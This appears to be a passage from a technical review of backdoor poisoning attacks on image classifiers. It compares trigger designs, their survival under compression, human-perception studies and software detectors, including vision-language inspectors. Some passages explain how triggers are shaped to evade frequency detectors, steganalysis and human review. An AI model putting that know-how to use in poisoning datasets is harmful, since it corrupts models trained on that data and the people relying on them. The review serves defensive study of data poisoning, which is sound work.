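| Attack | CIFAR-10, compressed | CIFAR-10, adapted | GTSRB, compressed | GTSRB, adapted | CelebA, compressed | CelebA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 12.5% | 94.9% | 30.6% | 89.3% | 31.2% | 92.3% |
| BppAttack | 44.2% | 96.2% | 42.3% | 87.2% | 32.7% | 96.0% |
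| WaNet | 77.6% | 98.4% | 72.3% | 93.9% | 79.0% | 98.9% |

In their original tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, BppAttack and WaNet had attack success rates of at least 98.8%. Ordinary JPEG compression reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 to 10.8% for FTrojan, 43.9% for BppAttack and 73.3% for WaNet.

WaNet held up best under compression, probably because a warp moves whole edges and shapes. BppAttack depends on exact colour levels, and compression fills in the values between them. But WaNet's advantage was not reliable. With MobileNetV2, a smaller network, WaNet's ASR on compressed CIFAR-10 images was only 16.7%.

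A failed backdoor can still reduce the model's accuracy on clean images. In the ResNet18 test on CIFAR-10, that accuracy was 84.7% with WaNet and 93.6% without an attack. The likely cause, as in M-to-N without its recovery network, is that the poisoned images had wrong labels but too weak a trigger for the model to associate with them. An attacker may lose both the backdoor and the normal accuracy that was supposed to hide it.

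Clean-label attacks were vulnerable too. Narcissus had an ASR of 17.3% on compressed GTSRB images, and adaptation raised it to only 50.3%.

When Li and colleagues removed the trigger but kept the adapted compression, the attack success rate was still 41–48%, compared with 84–94% with both. The classifier had evidently learned to respond to traces of the compression as well as to the trigger, which accounts for part of the restored success.

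Adaptation also works only if the file reaches the victim unchanged. When Li and colleagues recompressed adapted FTrojan images with JPEG, the ASR on GTSRB fell to 25.6% at quality 90 and 17.9% at quality 75. A website that recompresses uploads could therefore disable the attack even if no one is looking for it. The adapted files can also be larger, which a curator could measure. For FTrojan, they averaged 1.04 KiB, compared with 0.79 KiB for normally compressed images.

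Li and colleagues also designed an attack whose trigger is a pattern of compression quality across the image. It had an ASR of at least 99.9% in all their main tests with a single target label, at a PSNR of 37.4 dB. It withstood further JPEG compression much better than FTrojan did, keeping an ASR of 89–96% at quality 75 and 73–80% at quality 50. This attacker, too, must control how the poisoned files are first compressed.

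In a separate test, redesigning the Narcissus trigger to withstand one compressor raised its attack success rate on GTSRB from 23.5% to 67.5%. With a different compressor, the redesigned trigger's success rate was 11.1%. An attacker who adapts a trigger to one kind of processing may therefore gain little against another.

### Visible objects as triggers

In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) drop the requirement that a poisoned image resemble the original. Their attack, VSSC, uses an image generator to add an ordinary object that suits the scene, such as a red flower beside a dog. People reviewing the images don't have the originals, so the object only has to look as if it belongs there.

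VSSC uses a generator to add a visible object, such as a red flower, to each picture. The object can be large enough to survive distortions that destroy faint pixel changes. In the reported experiments, the attack still works after the picture is blurred, or printed and photographed again. The attacker can also place a real red flower in front of a camera, which isn't possible with a pattern of tiny pixel changes. Because the generator draws the flower differently each time, the model has to learn to recognize it in various positions and lighting conditions, which should also make the backdoor less sensitive to distortion.

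A flower that covers hundreds of pixels keeps its general shape and colour after a 3 × 3 blur, whereas a BadNets patch may lose most of its contrast. A visible trigger therefore also needs broad features to survive processing.

An object trigger would also usually score badly on PSNR, and the generator has to produce a convincing picture every time. VSSC uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to reject pictures in which the object is missing or looks unnatural. Common objects are also risky triggers, since a real red flower in a photograph could activate the backdoor by accident.

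### Do faint triggers work on other kinds of model?

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, which build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Vision transformers instead divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Lin and colleagues designed their triggers with ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and tested them on both kinds of model.

| Poisoning rate | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
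|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 72.0% | 79.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.39% | 85.8% | 90.7% | 57.7% |
| 0.62% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 75.4% |

IU's triggers transferred well to the larger convolutional network but poorly to the transformer, especially when few images were poisoned. Tajalli and colleagues also got weak results for WaNet and BppAttack on a vision transformer. But LADDER's faint trigger reached an ASR of at least 99.4% on a transformer on CIFAR-10, even when the surrogate was a convolutional network. IU's triggers exploit features that ResNet-18 already has, and the victim has only a few examples of each trigger to learn from. LADDER uses one fixed pattern and normally poisons 5% of the images, which gives a different model more opportunity to learn the trigger.

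Even visible triggers can fail when a model's early layers are frozen. In Arazzi and Nocera's experiments, three standard visible patch triggers had attack success rates between 4% and 19%. The frozen layers had not learned to respond to the patches and could not change, so greater visibility helped little. Arazzi and Nocera's own attack worked because it used features that those layers already responded to.

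Self-supervised models are likely to be hard to attack with some faint triggers for another reason. These models learn without labels, often by producing similar features for distorted copies of the same picture. If training blurs some copies, the blur will remove a fine chessboard pattern, and the model will learn to give similar features to images with and without it. Random colour changes would likewise teach the model to ignore a trigger such as Color Backdoor's uniform shift. An attacker would need a faint change that differs from all the distortions used in training.

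## Can people pick out the altered images?

Researchers who propose a hidden trigger often test whether people can spot it. They usually report a fooling rate, which is the share of wrong answers. Whether a rate is high depends on the question people are asked. Random guessing gives a fooling rate of about 50% when they judge whether a single picture is altered, and 80% when they pick the altered picture out of five.

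### Judging pictures as genuine or altered

Nguyen and Tran tested whether people could spot images altered by WaNet, an attack that warps them slightly, and several later teams copied the test. They took 25 traffic-sign photographs from GTSRB, made an altered copy of each and mixed all 50 pictures together, so an attentive participant could compare each altered picture with its original. Then they taught 40 people how the attack works and asked them to mark each picture as genuine or not, which gave 2,000 answers. People missed 38.6% of the warped pictures and wrongly rejected 17.4% of the clean ones, so 28.0% of all answers were wrong. For each of the four older attacks in the test, no more than 7.7% of answers were wrong.

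People misjudged 28.0% of all the pictures, much better than the error rate of about 50% expected from guessing on a set with equal numbers of altered and genuine pictures. Nguyen and Tran describe the 38.6% error rate for altered pictures alone as not far from the 50% of random selection. But that rate has no fixed chance level, because someone who can't tell the difference could miss anywhere from none to all of the altered pictures, depending on how often they call a picture altered.

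Psychologists separate how well people can tell two kinds of picture apart from how readily they answer "altered". Let H be the share of altered pictures that people call altered, and F the share of clean pictures that they call altered. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. The sensitivity d′ is 0 when people can't tell the pictures apart. If they favour neither answer, a d′ of 1 means that 69% of their answers are right, and a d′ of 3 means 93%. The criterion c is positive when people are reluctant to answer "altered". For WaNet, H is 61.4% and F is 17.4%, so d′ is 1.2 and c is 0.3. People could often recognise the warp, and they leaned towards "genuine" when unsure.

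The table applies this formula to the published rates from three tests.

| Test by | Attack | Altered pictures missed | Clean pictures called altered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran | Visible patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 2.9 |
| Nguyen and Tran | Blend | 1.4% | 10.1% | 3.5 |
| Nguyen and Tran | WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 1.2 |
| Doan and colleagues | LIRA | 60.8% | 40.0% | 0.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Blend | 2.0% | 1.8% | 4.2 |
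| Wang and colleagues | BppAttack | 13.8% | 29.0% | 1.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | ISSBA | 33.8% | 34.8% | 0.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | WaNet | 42.3% | 28.5% | 0.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | VSSC | 58.5% | 44.0% | −0.1 |

Doan and colleagues tested LIRA in the same way, using 25 GTSRB photographs, their altered copies and 40 trained people. Participants called 60.8% of the altered pictures and 60.0% of the clean ones genuine, so they were guessing with a preference for "genuine". This is plausible, since LIRA's limit allows a stored pixel value to change by only about one level out of 255. But the paper's figures for four rival attacks match Nguyen and Tran's to the last decimal, which suggests that Doan and colleagues copied those figures instead of retesting the attacks. If so, there is no evidence that LIRA's participants would have noticed even a visible patch.

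VSSC adds a visible object to the picture, so it needs a different comparison. Wang and colleagues mixed 10 pictures in which their generator had added a harness with 10 clean pictures that already contained one. After explaining the attack, they asked 40 people to find the altered pictures, and 51.3% of the 800 answers were wrong. Because every picture contained a harness, participants couldn't rely on its presence, and the result suggests that the generated harnesses looked about as natural as real ones. For the other attacks, the clean pictures were ordinary ones and participants could look for any disturbance, so VSSC's higher fooling rate comes partly from a harder task.

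The results for BppAttack and WaNet are useful because nobody on the VSSC team designed either attack. People caught 86% of the BppAttack pictures, although the attack relies on people not noticing reduced colour depth. WaNet was harder to spot than in its designers' own test, but people still did clearly better than guessing. The pictures in the VSSC test were also larger, at 224 × 224 pixels instead of 32 × 32.

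### The same attacks in a test on faces

Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, attacked programs that distinguish real faces from AI-generated ones. They used three triggers: a broad smile, a smile on a younger face, and an optimised pattern that roughens the skin. They showed 22 participants the same number of pictures from each attack and counted how many the participants called poisoned.

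| Pictures | Called poisoned |
|---|---|
| Clean | 2.3% |
| WaNet | 6.8% |
| Smile and younger face | 9.1% |
| Rough skin | 11.4% |
| Smile | 13.6% |
| BadNets | 61.4% |
| ISSBA | 88.6% |
| Blend | 100% |

Every percentage is a multiple of 1/44, which suggests that each participant saw two pictures of each kind. In that case, WaNet's 6.8% is three answers, the 9.1% is four, and the clean pictures' 2.3% is one. The test can separate the obvious triggers from the subtle ones, but it can't rank the subtle ones or show that people noticed them.

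Participants missed 93% of WaNet's pictures in this test, compared with 42% in the test by Wang and colleagues. The higher miss rate is weak evidence that WaNet was better hidden, because these participants rarely called anything poisoned unless the sign was obvious. WaNet's d′ fell only from 0.8 to 0.5, and three answers are too few to establish that difference. ISSBA's d′ changed much more, rising from 0.8 to 3.2. Its encoder can leave visible traces on smooth surfaces such as skin, which may explain part of the increase.

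Participants failed to call the BadNets images poisoned in 39% of their answers, even though the trigger was a white square of 20 × 20 pixels in the corner. Some of them probably saw the square but did not take it as a sign of an attack, so a miss doesn't always mean that the change was invisible.

### Picking one picture out of several

Abad, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Sneaky Spikes*, tested triggers for neuromorphic data, which come from cameras that record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. Each pixel has only four possible values, so a trigger is hard to blend in. Twenty-five researchers, practitioners and students saw four pictures from recordings of hand gestures and had to pick the one that had been altered. Guessing would find it 25% of the time.

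| Trigger | Participants who found it |
|---|---|
| Square in a fixed place | 50.6% on average |
| Moving square | 73.3% on average |
| Square with automatically chosen place and colour | 84% on average |
| Generated trigger, strength 0.1 | 96% |
| Generated trigger, strength 0.01 | 4% |

Participants failed to find squares in the part of the picture with the most movement. Abad and colleagues conclude from the last row that people can't detect the generated trigger at a strength of 0.01. But only one of the 25 people (4%) answered correctly, and if all 25 had guessed independently, the chance of at most one right answer would be about 0.7%. Something probably drew them to a wrong picture, perhaps a clean one that looked suspicious. The trigger may well be invisible, but this result comes from very few answers, and one misleading clean picture could have strongly affected it.

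Abad and colleagues also compared these judgements with SSIM. The two partly agreed, as weaker generated triggers had higher SSIM scores and fewer people found them. But a fixed square in the middle of the picture and a generated trigger could have similar scores even though only the square was plainly visible. They conclude that neuromorphic data need a better measure. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reached a similar conclusion for ordinary images after a behavioural experiment found that neither pixel norms nor SSIM matched the point at which people begin to notice a difference.

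To test MEGATRON, Gong and colleagues showed volunteers each clean picture beside its altered version and asked them to choose the malicious one, so guessing would be right half the time. For about half of the pictures, fewer than 48% of the answers were right. This is close to guessing for a typical picture, but some of the others may have been easy to spot. In a separate test, volunteers who knew which picture was altered rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 5, and more than half of the altered pictures scored above 4.9. These ratings measure how alike the two pictures look, not whether people could identify the altered one.

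InvLBA alters images while a generator is making them. To test whether people could spot the changes, Xiang and colleagues prepared 200 groups of pictures for each of three datasets, each group with one altered and four clean pictures. They told 20 participants what backdoor triggers typically look like and asked them to find the altered picture. The fooling rate was 80.8% on CIFAR-10, 80.4% on ImageNet pictures and 79.5% on photographs of cars, compared with 80% for random guessing.

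A fooling rate of 80% and LIRA's 50.4% are both what guessing would produce in their respective tests, though 80% looks much more impressive. Subtracting the fooling rate from the guessing rate, then dividing by the guessing rate, gives a rough common scale, where 0% means guessing and 100% means people found every altered picture.

| Attack | Fooling rate | Rate from guessing | Improvement on guessing |
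|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, first test | 28.0% | 50% | 44% |
| Fixed square, neuromorphic data | 49.4% | 75% | 34% |
| LIRA | 50.4% | 50% | −1% |
| VSSC | 51.3% | 50% | −3% |
| InvLBA, average | 80.2% | 80% | 0% |

People often found the fixed square but had no success with LIRA, even though the two have almost the same fooling rate. The tests still aren't fully comparable on this scale because they used different pictures, participants and instructions. The scale also can't be applied to Han and colleagues' figures, which give only the share of pictures that people called poisoned.

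### How precise are the results?

The fooling rate p is the share of n independent answers that are wrong, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a fooling rate of 80%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points for 200 answers and 0.6 for 4,000. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±5.5 and ±1.2 points.

Xiang and colleagues report the average over 20 participants but do not state whether each participant judged all 200 groups. The three published rates suggest that each did, since all are consistent with 4,000 answers (20 participants times 200 groups). If there had been only 200 answers in total, every rate would be a multiple of 0.5%, but 80.78% and 80.43% are not.

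Even so, 4,000 answers from 20 people are not 4,000 independent judgements. A participant who discovers a telltale texture can use it again in every later group, and one who has misunderstood the task repeats the same mistake. If each person gives m answers, and ρ is the correlation between two answers by the same person, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)·ρ).

With 200 answers each, a correlation of only 0.02 raises the standard error from 0.6 to 1.4 points.

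Answers about the same pictures can also depend on each other, since most participants may choose a clean picture if it looks strange. In the extreme case, all 20 people pick the same picture in every group, and the test has only 200 independent results. The standard error would then be 2.8 points, and the CIFAR-10 result would still be compatible with a trigger that everyone recognises in 6% of the pictures and nobody recognises in the rest.

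The problem is worse for tests with few pictures. Wang and colleagues collected 800 answers per attack but used only 10 altered pictures, so a single picture that everyone recognised as altered would lower the fooling rate on altered pictures by up to 10 points. Adding participants would not solve this, because they would all judge the same 10 pictures.

Long tests also tire people, and 200 groups of five make 1,000 pictures for one dataset. A participant who loses interest and clicks at random has an expected fooling rate of 80%, the same as one who looks carefully but can't see the trigger. Xiang and colleagues don't report including any obvious triggers to check attention. The tests by Nguyen and Tran and by Wang and colleagues are stronger in this respect, because participants found nearly all the Blend pictures.

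In all of these tests, researchers assessed an attack of their own. They chose the pictures, the strength of each trigger and the instructions, and any of these choices could favour their attack, even unintentionally. The evidence is best for WaNet, because two rival teams also tested it. Both found that people missed its altered images more often than its designers had reported, but only the test by Wang and colleagues was large enough to show that people can still detect them.

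### How a curator's task differs

A curator normally sees only one version of a picture. In *Hide and Seek* (2022), a study of many attacks, the detection rate for one group of attacks was 72.9% when people compared the altered picture with its original, and about 50% when they had to decide whether a single picture was unnatural or malicious. The two tests also asked different questions, so seeing the original may not account for the whole difference.

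The same study found that picture size and quality affect how easily people notice alterations. Noise was harder to notice in complex photographs, and people found most alterations suspicious when the picture showed a simple object against a clean background. The 32 × 32 traffic signs in the WaNet and LIRA tests are tiny on a screen, and enlarging them makes everything look blurred or blocky, so they are a poor guide to other data.

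Most of these participants also knew that they were looking for an attack. *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (2024) suggests that people rarely notice one without a warning. It used pictures that turn into different ones when software shrinks them. Of 78 people shown only attacked pictures, with exaggerated traces of the alteration, fewer than 10% noticed the manipulation and only two identified the attack. In a later quiz that mixed attacked and clean pictures, people who had just learned about the attack found more of the attacked pictures than people who already knew about it, but they also wrongly flagged more clean ones. At least part of their advantage probably came from being more willing to suspect any picture.

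False alarms matter much more when few images are poisoned. Suppose a curator checks 10,000 images, of which 1% are poisoned with WaNet, and is as accurate as Nguyen and Tran's participants. The curator would flag about 61 of the 100 poisoned images and 1,720 clean ones, so about 97% of the flagged images would be clean. This difficulty doesn't show up in the tests because half or a fifth of their pictures are altered.

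A small test with text in *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) came closer to real conditions. Six doctoral students looked for poisoned sentences among 100 film-review excerpts, without labels or a time limit. The students did not know whether any were poisoned. One was, and two of the six found it. The researchers draw no conclusion because the test was so small and a real attack might poison far fewer than one in a hundred sentences.

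A curator can also look for wrong labels and repeated patterns, but none of these picture tests measured how much either helps.

### A better test

A good study would test both whether people can see a change and whether they would find the altered picture suspicious, because these are separate questions.

To test whether people can see the alterations, a study would show participants two pictures and ask whether they are identical. Half the pairs should be identical. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022) describes a careful version of this test with 50 people. They saw two pictures in a row for a tenth of a second each, with the order and numbers balanced so that guessing or favoring one answer would give an average accuracy of 50%. Every ten trials, they saw two obviously different pictures as a check that they were paying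 attention. A test of backdoor triggers should allow more viewing time, because a curator can look for longer than a tenth of a second.

To test whether altered pictures raise suspicion, a study would show participants one picture at a time, at its normal size and with its label. Each person should see only one version of any picture, so that remembering the original doesn't help. The alterations should vary in strength, including one that everyone can see. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used such a range with 330 people, who judged clean pictures and versions with changes of up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels out of 255. But each participant saw all five versions of the same ten pictures and could learn from comparing them.

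Asking participants to rate their confidence on a scale from "surely clean" to "surely altered" is better than offering a "could not tell" option, which *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) used. In that study, 11 people judged each face, and the majority answer was right for 47% of the faces at the weakest setting in one set of attacks and 61% at the strongest. With three possible answers, guessing would no longer be right 50% of the time, and a majority vote hides the few people who may be good at the task.

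The researchers would calculate d′ and c for each participant and average them, using a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between pictures. If 100 people each judge 50 altered and 50 clean pictures, random guessing would give each person's d′ a standard error of about 0.25 and the average d′ a standard error of about 0.03. Differences between people and between pictures would increase these errors, so the study should use several hundred pictures.

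Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that a trigger is invisible, because a small or careless study can miss a real one. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which d′ is small enough to ignore, such as 0.2, at which an unbiased viewer is right 54% of the time. They could then call the trigger practically invisible only if the whole confidence interval for d′ lies below the chosen limit and participants reliably found the obvious triggers.

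A separate group should search a large set containing very few altered images, without knowing how many there are. This would measure how many poisoned images a curator finds per hour and how many clean ones they wrongly discard. Ideally, a team that designed none of the attacks would run the study and publish every image and response.

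## Can software pick out images that people pass?

A program can register a change of one intensity level in a pixel, which is too faint for anyone to see. It is hard to tell whether such a change is suspicious, because clean photographs also contain noise, fine texture and compression traces. The methods below need only the images, unlike detectors that use the suspect model's internal features or weights.

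### Unusual frequencies

Detectors can look for unusual frequencies with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which also gives JPEG compression its wave patterns. Here it covers the whole image instead of small blocks. For one colour of an N × N image, the strength of each pattern is

D(k, l) = w_k · w_l · Σ x(i, j) · cos[π(i + ½)k / N] · cos[π(j + ½)l / N],

where the sum covers all pixels (i, j) and w_k and w_l are fixed scaling factors. Small k and l correspond to low frequencies, and large ones to high frequencies. In a 32 × 32 image, a chessboard of plus and minus two levels changes the strength of the finest pattern by about 52, and most photographs have very little there to begin with. Brightening the whole image by two levels adds 64 to the uniform pattern, but that strength is already in the thousands for most photographs.

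Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) found in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* that many kinds of triggers added fine detail of this kind. A pasted patch has sharp edges, and faint noise varies from pixel to pixel. Networks that generate images leave similar traces when they enlarge a small grid into a full picture.

One detector was trained to separate clean images from copies altered with white or coloured rectangles, random noise, shadows or a faint second picture, using the discrete cosine transform (DCT) of each image. For photographs 224 pixels wide, a weighted sum of the DCT values was enough. On 32 × 32 images, a weighted sum detected only 28% of the BadNets images, while a network with six convolutional layers detected 90.5%.

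The table gives the range across the triggers tested. Half of the test images were clean, so the false-alarm rates can be calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates.

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90.5–100% | 2.3% |
| GTSRB | GTSRB | 92.6–100% | 12.1% |
| PubFig | PubFig | 96.9–100% | 1.4% (12.1% in one test) |
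| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 96.2–100% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, adjusted with 100 GTSRB images | GTSRB | 45.7–100% | 9–17% |

The transform made a large difference. Without it, a detector trained on CIFAR-10 pixels found 1.4% of the BadNets images and at most 72% of the images with any one trigger.

None of the test triggers appeared in training, but several closely resembled the training alterations. For example, training on white rectangles in random places is good preparation for detecting a white square in a corner. A more serious weakness, shown in the fourth row, is that on an unfamiliar dataset the detector flagged most of the clean images as well as nearly all the triggered ones. After it was adjusted with 100 clean images from the new dataset and an altered copy of each, it raised fewer false alarms but found fewer than half of the Blend images.

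### Smoother triggers

Zeng and colleagues then designed a trigger to avoid their own detector. They repeatedly calculated a change that would push a classifier towards the target label, blurred it to remove fine detail, and added it to the trigger. The attack succeeded on more than 97% of images in both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. On GTSRB, the original detector found only 55% of the triggered images.

Further training on images with this trigger raised detection to 86%, but a defender would not normally have the attacker's trigger. Detecting triggers not seen in training is more useful, and a CIFAR-10 detector trained on one strong smooth trigger also found 89% of images with other blurred patterns, though those patterns made weaker attacks. Training on a plain blurred patch worked only for that same patch.

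Researchers who designed later attacks disagree about how well such triggers hide. Gao and colleagues, who designed DUBA, report that the smooth trigger leaves visible artefacts in the image and that the triggers of two other frequency-based attacks, FIBA and FTrojan, still show up in the spectrum. *3S-Attack* (2025) presents a trigger that changes very few frequencies. A detector trained on the spectra of known triggers caught some other attacks but missed this one.

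Rao, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain*, offer a reason why faint triggers tend to use fine detail. They used random noise as a trigger and restricted it to either high frequencies (fine detail) or low frequencies (broad shapes). The high-frequency trigger had a high attack success rate at a strength of 0.06, while the low-frequency trigger was less successful even at 0.8. They suggest that the model already uses broad shapes to recognize images, so a low-frequency trigger has more to compete with.

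Random noise makes a poor low-frequency trigger, but a well-designed one can be both smooth and faint, so attackers may not have to choose between a trigger that a frequency detector can find and one that people can see. LADDER, whose search favoured broad areas of light and dark, succeeded almost every time on CIFAR-10 at a PSNR of 44.8 dB. A detector that looks only for excess fine detail may not find such a trigger.

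### Steganalysis

Steganalysis is the statistical detection of hidden messages. Its simplest targets are messages written into the lowest bits of pixel values, as in one of the attacks by Li, Xue and colleagues. In *Poison Ink* (2021), people judged 50 clean images and 50 images altered in this way, and their error rate was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The same paper reports that the attack, although well hidden, failed on CIFAR-10.

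Software can detect these changes by counting how many pixels have each value. Pixel values form pairs that differ only in the lowest bit, such as 120 and 121. Overwriting that bit can turn 120 into 121 or the reverse, but never 121 into 122. Suppose an image has 600 values of 120 and 400 of 121. If an attacker replaces every lowest bit with a random one, the image will have about 500 of each. The counts within all the other pairs will even out in the same way, a pattern that would not be expected in clean photographs.

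A repeated word leaves an even clearer trace. In standard 8-bit text, "Apple" has 16 ones among its 40 binary digits, so repeating it would push every pair towards a ratio of 60 to 40. If the attacker writes the same text in the same order each time, all the poisoned images will have identical lowest bits, whereas two unrelated photographs agree on only about half of them. A program that printed the lowest bits as text would show the word.

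Adding or subtracting one level, as Zhong and colleagues do, avoids this levelling of pairs. Detectors can instead use a filter that subtracts the average of a pixel's four nearest neighbours from the pixel itself. In most of the picture, brightness changes gradually and the result is close to zero, but a chessboard trigger of plus and minus two levels becomes plus and minus four. Many steganalysis networks begin with filters of this kind and then learn which patterns in the filtered image indicate a hidden message.

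Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stego Battlefield*, tested eight detectors on twelve methods that hide pictures or text. The next table compares SRM+EC, which uses statistics chosen by hand, with the neural network SiaStegNet on one collection of photographs. The F1 score is 2h / (2h + f + m), where h is the number of altered images found, f the number of false alarms and m the number missed. A perfect detector scores 1, while a program that labelled every image as altered would score 0.67, because half the images in these test sets are clean.

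| Hiding method | What it hides | PSNR | SRM+EC, F1 | SiaStegNet, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMIH | Picture | 44.1 dB | 0.588 | 0.999 |
| StegFormer | Picture | 42.0 dB | 0.589 | 0.996 |
| CLPSTNet | Text | 41.6 dB | 0.509 | 0.981 |
| SteganoGAN | Text | 40.2 dB | 0.567 | 0.883 |
| HiDDeN | Text | 33.0 dB | 0.516 | 0.998 |

SiaStegNet detected DeepMIH's changes almost perfectly, even though DeepMIH had the highest PSNR. SteganoGAN was the hardest to detect, although it altered the images more than DeepMIH did. PSNR is therefore a poor guide to whether software can find a change. Detection is also fast, at about 1.5 milliseconds per image.

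These scores come from detectors trained on examples of the same hiding method and similar photographs. Sun and colleagues found that detectors performed far worse on unfamiliar methods or datasets. Zhu and colleagues had seen a similar weakness when their detector had no access to the attacker's encoder. A backdoor trigger may also be harder to find than these messages, because it only has to be recognisable, while a hidden picture or sentence needs thousands of bits.

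### Comparison with the original

If a curator has a trusted copy of the original file, a cryptographic hash shows whether anything has changed, and subtracting the original image from the suspect one gives the residual. Multiplying the residual by 50 would turn LIRA's one-level changes into an obvious pattern, and a WaNet warp would appear as outlines along the edges of objects. This test is much more conclusive than the statistical ones because the curator doesn't have to decide what a normal photograph looks like.

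Curators can rarely compare an image with its unaltered original. An attacker who contributes new photographs has the only unaltered copies, and a curator who already had a trusted copy of every image could train on those instead. The images that a running system receives are also new, so it has no trusted copies to compare them with.

The test is most practical when an attacker has altered well-known public pictures. Perceptual hashing, which matches near-copies, could find a match in an archive, and the curator could then subtract it from the suspect image. The archive copy must predate the attack. If a website has recompressed either copy, many pixel values will have changed by several levels, which can hide a trigger that changes values by only one level.

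### Comparison with a cleaned-up copy

A program that lacks the original image can make a substitute from the suspect one. A denoiser does this by smoothing away detail that it treats as noise, and an autoencoder trained on clean images can do it by rebuilding the picture. The program then subtracts the cleaned-up version R(x′) from the suspect image x′ and examines the difference for traces of a trigger.

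However, blurring also removes ordinary fine texture. If a plain sky contains a two-level chessboard trigger, the 1:2:1 blur cancels the trigger, changing every pixel by two levels. In a clean photograph of gravel whose pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 20 levels, the same blur changes pixels by about 16 levels on average. A threshold low enough to catch the altered sky would also flag the gravel, along with most pictures of grass, hair or cloth.

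A better denoiser preserves more real texture, but it may also preserve a trigger that resembles texture. The method also works poorly when the altered image still looks realistic. A slightly bent traffic sign still has sharp edges, and a photograph with shifted colours still looks like a photograph, so a denoiser is unlikely to reverse either change.

Averaging the differences over many images can help reveal a fixed trigger, because texture varies from one image to the next and largely cancels, while the trigger stays the same. But when only 0.3% of the images are poisoned, averaging over the whole dataset also shrinks a trigger that changes pixel values by two levels to 0.006 levels. Triggers that differ from image to image, such as ISSBA's, also partly cancel.

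### Vision-language models as inspectors

A vision-language model accepts images and text and can answer questions such as whether a photograph looks altered. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) had five of these models vote on 300 images, 100 each from CIFAR-10 and the face collections PubFig and LFW. Of these, 37 were poisoned and 263 were clean. The researchers instructed the models to check for stickers, unnatural makeup, digitally inserted accessories, noise and other signs of editing. An image counted as poisoned if at least three models flagged something suspicious.

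| Inspector | Poisoned images missed (of 37) | Clean images flagged (of 263) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 2 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 49 |
| o4-mini-high | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 2 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 8 |

The vote caught every poisoned image, but so did each of the two OpenAI models alone, with fewer false alarms. The other three models sometimes outvoted them on clean images. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled every CIFAR-10 image clean, missing all ten poisoned ones. Because the test included only 37 poisoned images, detecting all of them is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%.

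The triggers came from two attacks, Hidden Trigger and MakeupAttack, which paints lipstick, eyeliner or blush onto a face. Wahida and colleagues describe them as subtle, but their example images show visible patches or makeup. The models' instructions also listed these kinds of alteration. The study therefore shows that the models can find visible triggers when told what to look for, but it gives little evidence about faint ones.

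Stein, Mahyari and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Adversarial Defense*, included fainter triggers when they tested CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. They left CLIP unchanged and trained only a short sequence of artificial words to accompany "clean" and "backdoored". The program chooses whichever of the two texts better matches the image. They trained on five triggers at a time and tested on a sixth, with equal numbers of clean and triggered images.

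On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94% to 96% for four of the six triggers, including the faint noise pattern designed by Li, Xue and colleagues. It fell to 75% for a BadNets square and 59% for scattered BadNets pixels; guessing would give 50%. Stein and colleagues suggest that changing a few pixels barely affects CLIP's overall description of an image. How visible a trigger is to people is thus a poor guide to whether CLIP can detect it. When Stein and colleagues also switched between CIFAR-10 and GTSRB after training, accuracy ranged from 63% to 82%.

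Newer models have had easier tests of faint changes. In *VDiff-Bench*, Wan, Zheng and Chang (2026) gave eleven models pairs of similar images and asked them to choose the correct description of the difference. In one category, the images were faces with added random noise at a PSNR of about 24.6 dB. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models chose correctly every time, while Grok 4.3 did so for 5.3% of pairs. For changes in texture, mostly from smoothing, the best score was 87.6%. Every pair contained a real difference, so the test can't measure false alarms. Subtracting one image from the other would have revealed all of these changes, but a curator normally has only one of the two.

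In *Beyond Generation* (2026), the models judged whether faces were AI-generated, and GPT-5.2 did best, classifying 78.8% of single images correctly. The detection rate for Gemini's pictures was 90% when they contained an invisible watermark and 100% after it was removed. The watermark evidently did not reveal that the pictures were AI-generated, although removing it may have left other traces. None of these four studies tested a current vision-language model on a single photograph with a trigger as faint as LIRA's. A model that can run programs could compute a DCT or read the lowest bits, but it would get the same false alarms as any other user of those methods.

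### Why most flagged images are clean

Detectors face the same problem as human curators when few images are poisoned, because most of the images they flag are clean. If p is the poisoning rate, d the share of poisoned images that the detector flags and f the share of clean images that it flags, then the poisoned share of all flagged images is

d·p / [d·p + f·(1 − p)].

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 images and a poisoning rate of 0.3%, and a detector flags 95% of the poisoned images and 5% of the clean ones. It flags 285 of the 300 poisoned images and 4,985 of the 99,700 clean ones, so only 5.4% of the flagged images are poisoned.

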